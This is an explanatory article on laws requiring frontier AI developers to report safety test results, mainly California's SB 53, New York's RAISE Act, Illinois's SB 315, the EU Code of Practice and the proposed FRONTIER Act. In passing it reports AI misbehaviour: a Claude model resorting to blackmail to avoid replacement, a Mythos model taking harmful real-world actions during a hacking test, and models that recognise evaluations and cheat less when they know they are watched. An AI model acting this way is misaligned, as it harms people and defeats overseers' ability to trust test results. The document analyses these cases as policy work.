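# Mandatory reporting of AI safety test results to government, and its enforcement by private lawsuit

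## Background: safety tests, reporting duties and civil lawsuits

Some governments require companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models to report their safety test results to a public office. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to send specified information to a government body, whether or not the public ever sees it. In the United States, President Biden created this duty by executive order in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and three states have since written narrower duties into law. Those states leave it to their attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, to sue companies that fail to report. It is unsettled whether private people should also be able to sue.

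The duties fall on developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more computing power than a legal threshold. Most US texts set this threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. State laws reserve their heavier duties for large frontier developers, which are companies that train frontier models and also pass a size threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the size threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue, according to *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

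### What developers test

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer tests whether the model could do serious harm and whether its safeguards hold. Most of this testing covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and autonomy, meaning how far the model can act without human oversight or escape its developer's control. SB 53 similarly defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of one of these kinds.

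Much of the work is red-team testing, in which people or programs try to make a model do harm or break its rules. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually by dedicated teams that adopt an adversary's methods. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) describes an informal version in an MIT classroom. Within an hour, students had bypassed the safeguards of several chatbots and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, with protocols for making them. Other tests check for bad behaviour that no user asked for. In one experiment, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model resorted to blackmail.

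A red-team test records what a model did under particular conditions. A risk assessment is the developer's judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of how likely and how severe a model's harms are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of such assessments from developers' 2025 publications. OpenAI rated its risk levels as medium for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and that a revision within months might reach the critical level itself. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In each case, the company interpreted its test scores against thresholds it had chosen, so a law that requires assessments gives the government different information from one that requires test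 results.

Testing continues after release because the model keeps changing. A developer may retrain it, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards, and any of these can give it abilities that the first tests missed. Companies also use models internally before giving outsiders access, and Bennett points out that the most serious risks may emerge at that stage.

Safety tests are less reliable than the word "test" suggests. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues called evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and warned that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, in which case a test may understate what the model would do in ordinary use. Even an accurate report to government therefore leaves out whatever the tests could not detect.

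### Why the developer knows more than anyone else

Outsiders can usually test a commercial model only in the form the company sells. The developer holds the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), the versions without safeguards, the records of internal use and the results it chose not to publish. Independent evaluators get early access to some models, but on the developer's terms. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required companies to disclose how much access they gave these evaluators and any limits they set on what the evaluators could tell the public or the government.

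Bommasani and colleagues use the history of tobacco and oil to explain why this imbalance matters. Companies in both industries misrepresented what they knew while governments were deciding what to do. The working group acknowledges that the comparison has limits. It does not suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives, and many AI companies voluntarily publish test findings in documents called system cards or model cards. But the cards vary widely in detail, as Bennett notes, and a card with little detail can make a model look safer than a competitor's.

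A more recent case shows how much a government may depend on what a developer discovers about its own model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, this led the Trump White House to consider for the first time whether the government should review models before release.

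### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Laws on frontier AI can require a developer to report safety test results to the government, publish them, report incidents, or obtain a licence. Public debate often fails to distinguish these requirements, although they give different information to different audiences.

A duty to report results requires the developer to send its findings to an office named in the law (the receiving body), and the public may never see them. SB 53 contains a narrow duty of this kind. Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

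Under a publication rule, the developer makes a document public instead of sending it to the government, and anyone can read it, including officials. SB 53 relies mainly on this method. A large frontier developer must post its safety framework on its website and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a company that already puts this information in its system cards complies. The law firm contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators. Legislators can switch between the two methods late in drafting. In July 2025 SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use, but by September the legislature had replaced publication with the confidential summaries.

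A duty to report incidents applies only after an event, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, whereas a duty to report test results provides information before any harm occurs. In California, a model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring may count as a critical safety incident if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, so the incident duty does not cover what a red team finds in such a test.

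A licence differs from these reporting and disclosure duties because the government can refuse it. A developer that has filed its reports, published its framework and disclosed its incidents may release the model whatever the documents contain. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023, but the state laws that followed were less strict. Some proposals fall between disclosure and licensing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged that risk itself, without needing anyone's permission to release the model, and been answerable for that decision in court afterwards.

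### Civil actions, public and private

A civil action is a lawsuit in which one party asks a court to make another party do something, stop doing something or pay money. Unlike a criminal prosecution, it cannot end in a prison sentence. In American courts, the party that sues generally has to show that its case is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction.

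An attorney general brings a civil action on behalf of the public. The office need not have suffered any injury itself, and penalties normally go to public funds. The office also chooses its cases. If it lacks the staff, evidence or will to pursue a company, citizens usually cannot compel it to do so.

Private plaintiffs sue on their own behalf, usually for compensation or a court order. To sue a company for breaking a statute, they need a private right of action, which is a legal entitlement to sue over the breach. In most courts they must also show a personal injury that the court can remedy. Both requirements are harder to meet when a company fails to file a report, because the company owes the report to the government, and the people it might have protected may never learn that it wasn't filed.

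One bill can use government enforcement for some wrongs and private lawsuits for others. In the July 2025 draft of SB 53 that Bennett analysed, only the Attorney General could seek civil penalties for a breach of the transparency duties. An employee who suffered retaliation for disclosing a danger could sue the developer, ask for a temporary order during the case, and recover legal fees after winning.

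### From a federal order to state law

The American reporting duty began with Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until federal guidance on such tests existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not require companies to run these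 tests, so a company could reduce what it had to report by testing less.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law passed during the Korean War. The Act lets the President collect information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department reasoned that because manufacturers were building AI into military equipment, the government needed to know how reliable and secure the models were and what an adversary could do with them. An analysis from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University called the order a significant overreach that used the Act beyond its intended scope to regulate AI.

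The department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) sets out step by step:

- Each quarter, a company would notify the department by email of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any very large computing cluster, under way or planned for the next six months.
- The department would reply with questions, including questions about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
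- It would have 14 days to complete a deficient answer and seven to clarify one.

The answers would stay confidential unless the President found that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. The department itself estimated that zero to 15 companies passed the thresholds and that the survey would take respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for firms of this size.

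The rule never became final. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). CIO Dive reports that he considered the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Because the duty rested on an executive order rather than a statute written for AI, he could end it by signing another order.

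California had meanwhile tried to enact a much stricter law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. It would have banned unreasonably risky releases and required a way to shut the model down, yearly independent audits, and statements of compliance and incident reports to the Attorney General, who could have brought a civil action. According to Bennett, penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

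Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object in the message to reports or lawsuits. He called for clear, enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors" and for rules based more firmly on evidence.

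Newsom then asked three scholars to lead a working group, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know about their models and outsiders can check it through measures such as third-party evaluation and whistleblower protections. They treated adverse event reporting as a separate tool, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm. SB 53 put much of this into law three months later, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed along similar lines.

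As of December 2026, these three state laws are in place, and each leaves enforcement of its reporting duties to the attorney general. Federal review before release is voluntary. Several leading companies have testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards office. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers are also asked to give agencies up to 30 days with a new model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this arrangement as "stopping short of formal licensing".

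## Which test results must be reported

Safety tests produce records at several levels of detail, and laws on frontier AI differ mainly in which level they require companies to report. Raw logs contain every prompt, every reply and, when the model works as an agent, every command it ran. Testers use the logs to write a full report with the method, the scoring and all the results. A summary condenses that report into a few paragraphs, and a bare conclusion gives only the verdict, for instance that the risk of biological misuse is low. Officials can rescore the test if they have the logs, and they can dispute its method if they have the full report. With a summary, they can compare the company's account with what they know from other sources, but with only a conclusion, they have to decide whether to trust the company.

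California, New York and Illinois require summaries of test results. The European Union's code of practice calls for something close to a full report with a small sample of the logs attached. None of the four requires complete logs.

### The operative words

As enacted, *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires developers to publish risk summaries when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and to send the state confidential summaries on internal use. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and the engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), copy both requirements almost word for word. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster), a law firm's account of the version that the governor signed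 in July 2026, lists the same requirements. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

The European arrangement rests instead on the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", its term for the large-scale dangers of such models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, sets out one way to meet those obligations, and companies choose whether to sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. For each model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which it makes available to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

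| Regime | Document | Operative words | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public report at release | "summaries" of risk assessments and of "the results of those assessments" | Summary |
| California, SB 53 | Confidential internal-use summary | "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" | Summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two documents | Nearly identical | Summary, with power to require more |
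| Illinois, SB 315 | The same two documents, and a yearly audit report from 2028 | Release summaries "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims" | Summary, with an outside check on compliance |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report to the AI Office | "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" | Full report, with samples from the logs |

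In the three states, officials learn the results of pre-release tests from the developer's website, like the public. The only risk findings that developers must routinely send them are in the internal-use summary, which is due every three months unless the developer has another reasonable schedule. The summary covers a danger that release documents can miss, because a model used inside the company may have access to systems that customers cannot reach. SB 53 requires the developer's safety framework (its published procedures for managing catastrophic risk) to address internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

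The provision requires a developer to summarise "any" assessments of internal use, so the summary covers only the assessments the developer has made. The provision sets no minimum number of assessments, does not list what the summary must contain, and does not specify what a developer should send after a quarter with no assessments.

The Code requires far more in the Model Report. For each relevant evaluation, signatories must explain how they ran the test, which tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they did to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation). They must compare the scores across versions of the model and, where they can, with human performance. They must attach at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, plus any individual run that matters to understanding a risk, and supply more samples if the AI Office asks. The report must also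 justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, state the safety margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

### What a summary may leave out

None of the three state laws defines "summary", so a developer can omit the scores, the number of attempts, the task wording, the disagreements among graders and the results for earlier versions, and still have summarised its assessment. SB 53 encourages, but expressly does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures.

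Whole tests can also fall outside the duty. The release summaries cover only assessments that a developer conducts under its own framework, so they need not include an experiment that one of its research teams runs for another purpose. They also cover only catastrophic risk, so they can omit a finding that the model helps with small frauds. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form elsewhere. If a developer judges that its model's advice on pathogens is no better than a textbook's, it can treat that advice as outside the definition, and a reader of the summary cannot check whether the judgement is right.

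Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A company that writes its own summary has less need of this power, because it can leave out a sensitive detail without having to explain a redaction. The Code leaves less room for such omissions, because it lists what the Model Report must contain and the AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires.

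The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer may therefore leave information out, as long as the remaining text does not mislead. It is hard to tell from the statutes when an omission makes the remaining text misleading.

### One biological-weapons test under each regime

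In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new model in January on 50 tasks that a novice would need to complete to make a biological weapon. Expert graders find that the model gives usable help with 38 of them. The danger threshold in the company's framework is 20. The company retrains the model, repeats the test in March, finds usable help with only four tasks, and releases the March version.

In California the company could publish a statement that it assessed the model for help with biological weapons, found it below the threshold after further safety training, and involved no outside evaluators. That would summarise the assessment and its result without giving either the 38 or the four. Whether the company must mention the January test depends on whether the January and March versions are the same "frontier model". SB 53 counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning towards a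 model's total, which suggests that they are one model, but the same clause describes fine-tuning as a change to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that they are two. If they are two, the company may leave out the January test, provided that nothing it writes implies that the model passed at the first attempt.

The confidential summary probably would not include these results either. If engineers used the January version for their own work, the company would have to summarise any assessment of the danger from that use, but a test of what a novice outside the company could do with the model is arguably not such an assessment.

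The answer is the same under New York's RAISE Act, at least until the state's new AI office within the Department of Financial Services makes rules. The Act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency, and gives as examples follow-up information on incidents, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the delivery of frameworks to the office. The examples don't include test scores, but the list is open-ended, and a rule requiring companies to report results from before retraining would seem to fit the provision's purpose.

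In Illinois the company would publish the same summary in a machine-readable form. This makes summaries easier to compare but adds no content to a summary without numbers. The audit could matter more, because from 2028 an independent auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, which could include the January results. The Illinois bill requires the auditor to judge whether the company substantially complied with the Act. If the framework required the company to stop and retest above 20, the auditor would check that it did so. The auditor would not judge whether four out of 50 is safe enough, and the state would receive a redacted copy of the report.

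Under the EU Code, the January result very probably belongs in the Model Report, since a score almost twice the company's own danger line is relevant to understanding the risk. The AI Office would also learn whether retraining removed the dangerous knowledge or only taught the model to refuse, which would leave that knowledge available to anyone who bypassed the refusals. Signatories must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk with the model fully elicited. If the model had only learned to refuse, the figure for the fully elicited model would be close to 38. A state summary could give only the figure with safeguards in place.

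The five random samples are a weaker check. If the AI Office received five of the 50 answers from the March test, the chance that they included at least one of the four harmful ones would be about 35 percent. For the January test, with 38 harmful answers, it would be above 99.9 percent. Small samples often miss rare failures, which is presumably why the Code separately requires signatories to provide any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, though the signatory decides which runs those are.

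### Hard cases

**Unfinished tests.** If the company had stopped the March test after ten tasks, the state laws might not have required it to report the scores. Those laws require summaries of assessments and their results, and an abandoned test may not count as an assessment. The Code requires "all results" and makes no exception for partial ones, so a signatory would have to include the ten scores if they were relevant.

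Late results cause a similar problem. A company may release a model while a long test is still running and get unfavorable results a week later. In the three states, the release duty does not require a new summary until the company deploys a new or substantially modified model, and the company's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. A signatory of the Code must update its Model Report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that a development has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. But if the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may come up to 15 business days late. The interim version must include the company's reasons for proceeding but need not include its test results.

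**Tests by outside evaluators.** In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published an account on 4 August. The state provisions on test results place duties on developers, so an evaluator in AISI's position would not have to file anything. Giving a model to an evaluator does not count as deployment, so it does not trigger a public report. At release the developer must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but the summary includes the evaluators' findings only if they form part of an assessment under the developer's framework.

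The Code requires signatories to include in the Model Report any available reports from the independent evaluators who took part. This requirement is subject to existing confidentiality agreements and leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings. An agreement that forbids an evaluator to share its report could therefore keep that report out of the Model Report. The signatory would still have to include the underlying results if it has them and they are relevant.

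**Models that stay inside the company.** A developer doesn't have to publish a summary of a model's risks unless it releases the model. If it uses the model internally and assesses that use, the assessment goes into the next confidential summary. If it shelves the model after an alarming test, the state laws don't require it to report the result, even though the weights still exist and someone could steal them. The Model Report is also due only when a company places a model on the market. Reports on other models must describe at a high level how the company expects its future models to differ in abilities and tendencies, so the AI Office may get some warning, but it won't get the test result.

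This gap leaves out some of the results a government might most want, because a company that abandons a model that proved too dangerous has learned something about what the next company's model may do.

The state laws do not prescribe particular tests. They require a large frontier developer to write a framework and comply with it, so a developer that skips a test included in its framework is in breach, but one that left the test out usually is not. By contrast, the EU's AI Act itself requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, as CSET notes. Whether reporting duties discourage testing depends on the penalties and lawsuits that may follow.

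Developers can skip outside testing more easily. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time the company had done so. A state summary must be accurate about how far outside evaluators took part, but the developer need not explain why a particular evaluator did not. The Code requires a signatory to give a justification only if no independent evaluator took part.

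### When the model recognises the test

A complete and truthful report can still mislead if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

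A model that considers that it might be in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is in one, and may not act differently if it has. But testers can no longer assume that the model is unaware of being observed.

Anthropic's own measure is more closely tied to behaviour. The company used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such cases in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises the model's system card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers know that the results may be distorted but cannot correct for it.

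*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on how telling a model about a test changes its behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, given a task that invited cheating, cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The post calls its findings very tentative, and this comparison covers only one added line in one environment. Still, it shows how a report might be accurate but misleading. A developer whose tests were as easy to recognise as the labelled prompt would report 7 percent for a model that cheats in 34 percent of runs when the prompt doesn't mention a test.

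The ban on misleading statements would probably not reach such a report, because the developer would have made it in good faith and, given the test, reasonably. The state laws also do not require a summary to mention how often the model recognised that it was being tested. The Code does not name this problem, but it handles it somewhat better. The AI Office may see a model remark on the test in the Code's random samples. Signatories also report changes that affect how well safeguards work, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

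Test recognition weakens good results more than bad ones. In AISI's hacking test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model gave invalid reasons for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought the setting was a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be the cause. In the invented biological-weapons case, the 38 harmful answers would count whatever the model believed about its situation. Test recognition casts doubt on the later score of four, which is the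 result a state summary would rest on.

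## Who must report, when, and to which government body

Whether a company must report depends on how much computing power it used to train its model and, for most of the duties, on how much money it makes. Both are easy to measure before a model does any harm, but they are only rough guides to danger, and some companies that might worry a government have to report very little.

### The thresholds, applied to three companies

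California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds, which are 10^26 operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in yearly revenue for a large frontier developer. Companies that pass only the computing threshold have light duties. They must report critical safety incidents and, according to the California Assembly analysis of SB 53, publish a high-level transparency report. The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission.

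The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would keep the 10^26 threshold and add two size tiers based on both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. For a very large one, the figures would be $5 billion and $10 billion.

A laboratory that earns $6 billion a year, spends $8 billion a year on AI and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations would have every duty in every regime. In the three states, it would have to publish a framework and its release summaries, submit its internal-use summaries and report incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a very large developer.

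The states and the FRONTIER Act would classify a small laboratory with a very large model differently. Suppose it earns $20 million a year, spends $500 million a year and trains with 2 × 10^26 operations. The states would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would owe no framework, no summary of its risk assessments and no internal-use summary. Under the FRONTIER Act, its $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending over 36 months would make it a large developer. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would probably have exempted the laboratory because it covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue.

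If the same laboratory sold nothing, it would drop to the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier however much it spent, because a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to be in a higher one. It would still have to report incidents and publish a report if it released a model. But the risk assessments in that report are those a developer makes under its safety framework, which the bill requires only large developers to have. A company could therefore spend $10 billion building a powerful model in private and tell the government almost nothing unless it had an incident to report.

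The third company downloads another developer's model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, fine-tunes it with another 10^24 operations and sells the result. The product is a frontier model, but California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the company itself used, so the company probably doesn't have to report anything. The original developer's summaries don't cover a version whose safeguards another company has weakened.

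A model can pass the threshold of 10^26 operations without any company qualifying as a frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26, but neither company has used that much. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a model is generally responsible for the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original's computing power. The fine-tuning in this example used 22 percent, which is below that level.

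Legislators can adjust these thresholds as training methods change. Fisher Phillips notes in *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. The bill asks officials to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The sponsors were more worried about covering too many companies. One sponsor argues, in a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, that tying the duties to heavy AI spending leaves smaller innovators free to build.

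### What starts the clock

Published reports are due by the time the model becomes available. The FRONTIER Act has one exception. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may postpone publication, but only if it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time it supplies the model.

Internal-use summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer may choose another reasonable interval, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The FRONTIER Act would require a federal official to agree to the change.

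Incidents have the shortest deadlines. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for ordinary incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the June draft with the state laws. If a company discovers at 5 p.m. on a Friday that its model escaped control and injured someone, and the danger has passed, it has until 5 p.m. on Monday to report to New York and Illinois, but until the Saturday two weeks later to report to California. A company covered by all three laws will have to work to the shorter deadline anyway.

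The EU's code of practice sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would begin when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company could not delay its report by prolonging an internal investigation. The bill would also cover more events than California's law, which counts theft of model weights or loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke out of a test environment and engineers shut it down before it hurt anyone, the developer would usually not have to report it to California. It probably would have to report it to the federal office, but this is uncertain because the bill does not define loss of control.

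### What the receiving bodies can do

A government office that receives a worrying report may have no power to act on it. With more authority, it could demand the evidence behind the report, order an independent check, or stop the release.

| Receiving body | Main expertise | Can it ask for more? | Can it order a test or audit? | Can it block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Disaster response | No | No | No |
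| New York's AI office, in the Department of Financial Services | Supervising banks and insurers | Yes, by making rules | No | No |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | Disaster response | No power over test results | No, but the law itself requires yearly audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose AI | Yes | Yes, and it can test models itself | Yes |
| CAISI | Testing AI models | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees | No |
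| Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A new office | Partly | Yes, for very large developers | Yes, in an emergency |

California's office is the clearest case of a body that only receives reports. The bill text published by Sidley requires it to set up a channel through which developers and the public can report incidents. It also writes a yearly anonymised report on incidents. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* adds that the office may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. The office coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires, so it is a sensible place to send a warning that people are in danger. It is less obviously able to judge whether a developer has underestimated the risk that a model will evade its monitors, and SB 53 gives it no power to see the underlying tests if it has doubts.

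New York put its office inside a financial regulator, which has experience examining reluctant companies. The office can add reporting requirements, which could make it the most demanding of the three state offices, depending on the rules it writes.

Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk. The European Commission, which the Office is part of, can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

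CAISI's staff test frontier models, so they have the expertise to question a developer's results, which California's office lacks. But no statute requires companies to send CAISI anything, as one does for California's office.

### The federal designs

Four proposals in Congress would give a federal body more authority. They differ mainly in whether officials would receive information, receive the model itself, or decide whether it can be released.

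Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would have made CAISI the body that receives reports. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would write CAISI into law and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director. Developers would have had 15 days to report incidents to CAISI, the same deadline as in California. The draft also included a three-year limit on state laws about model development.

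The two representatives turned the draft's core into a bill seven weeks later. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five cosponsors. The bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and move the work from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

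Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would require all frontier developers to report incidents and publish a report at release. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, hire an auditor each year and send summaries of the risks from internal use. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, and would give Congress an aggregate report on incidents each year. The Under Secretary could add to the required contents of incident reports by regulation, and could see the material behind a verifier's assessment of a very large developer. But the bill contains no general power to demand documents, so if a smaller developer filed a report that met the rules but had little detail, the office could not compel it to hand over its logs.

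Large developers would also have to register by filing a disclosure statement that lists their owners and contacts. They could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement, and they would owe $10,000 for each day without one. Registration would differ from a licence because the Under Secretary would have no power under the bill to turn down a company that files accurately and pays the fee.

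For other breaches of Section 4, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so an incident report 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million. The US Attorney General could sue for the penalty and for an order to comply. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the confidential reports and then bring the same kind of case, but a federal suit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. The bill gives private people no right to sue a developer over a missing report.

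Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days after making a preliminary determination that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order, which requires a full written finding, could last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on this ground. Developers would not need permission to release a model, so the Secretary would have to learn of the danger in time to act.

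In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have long worked on nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code and model weights. A company that released an advanced model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Officials could run their own tests instead of relying on a company's account of its results, but they would have to guard the weights against theft.

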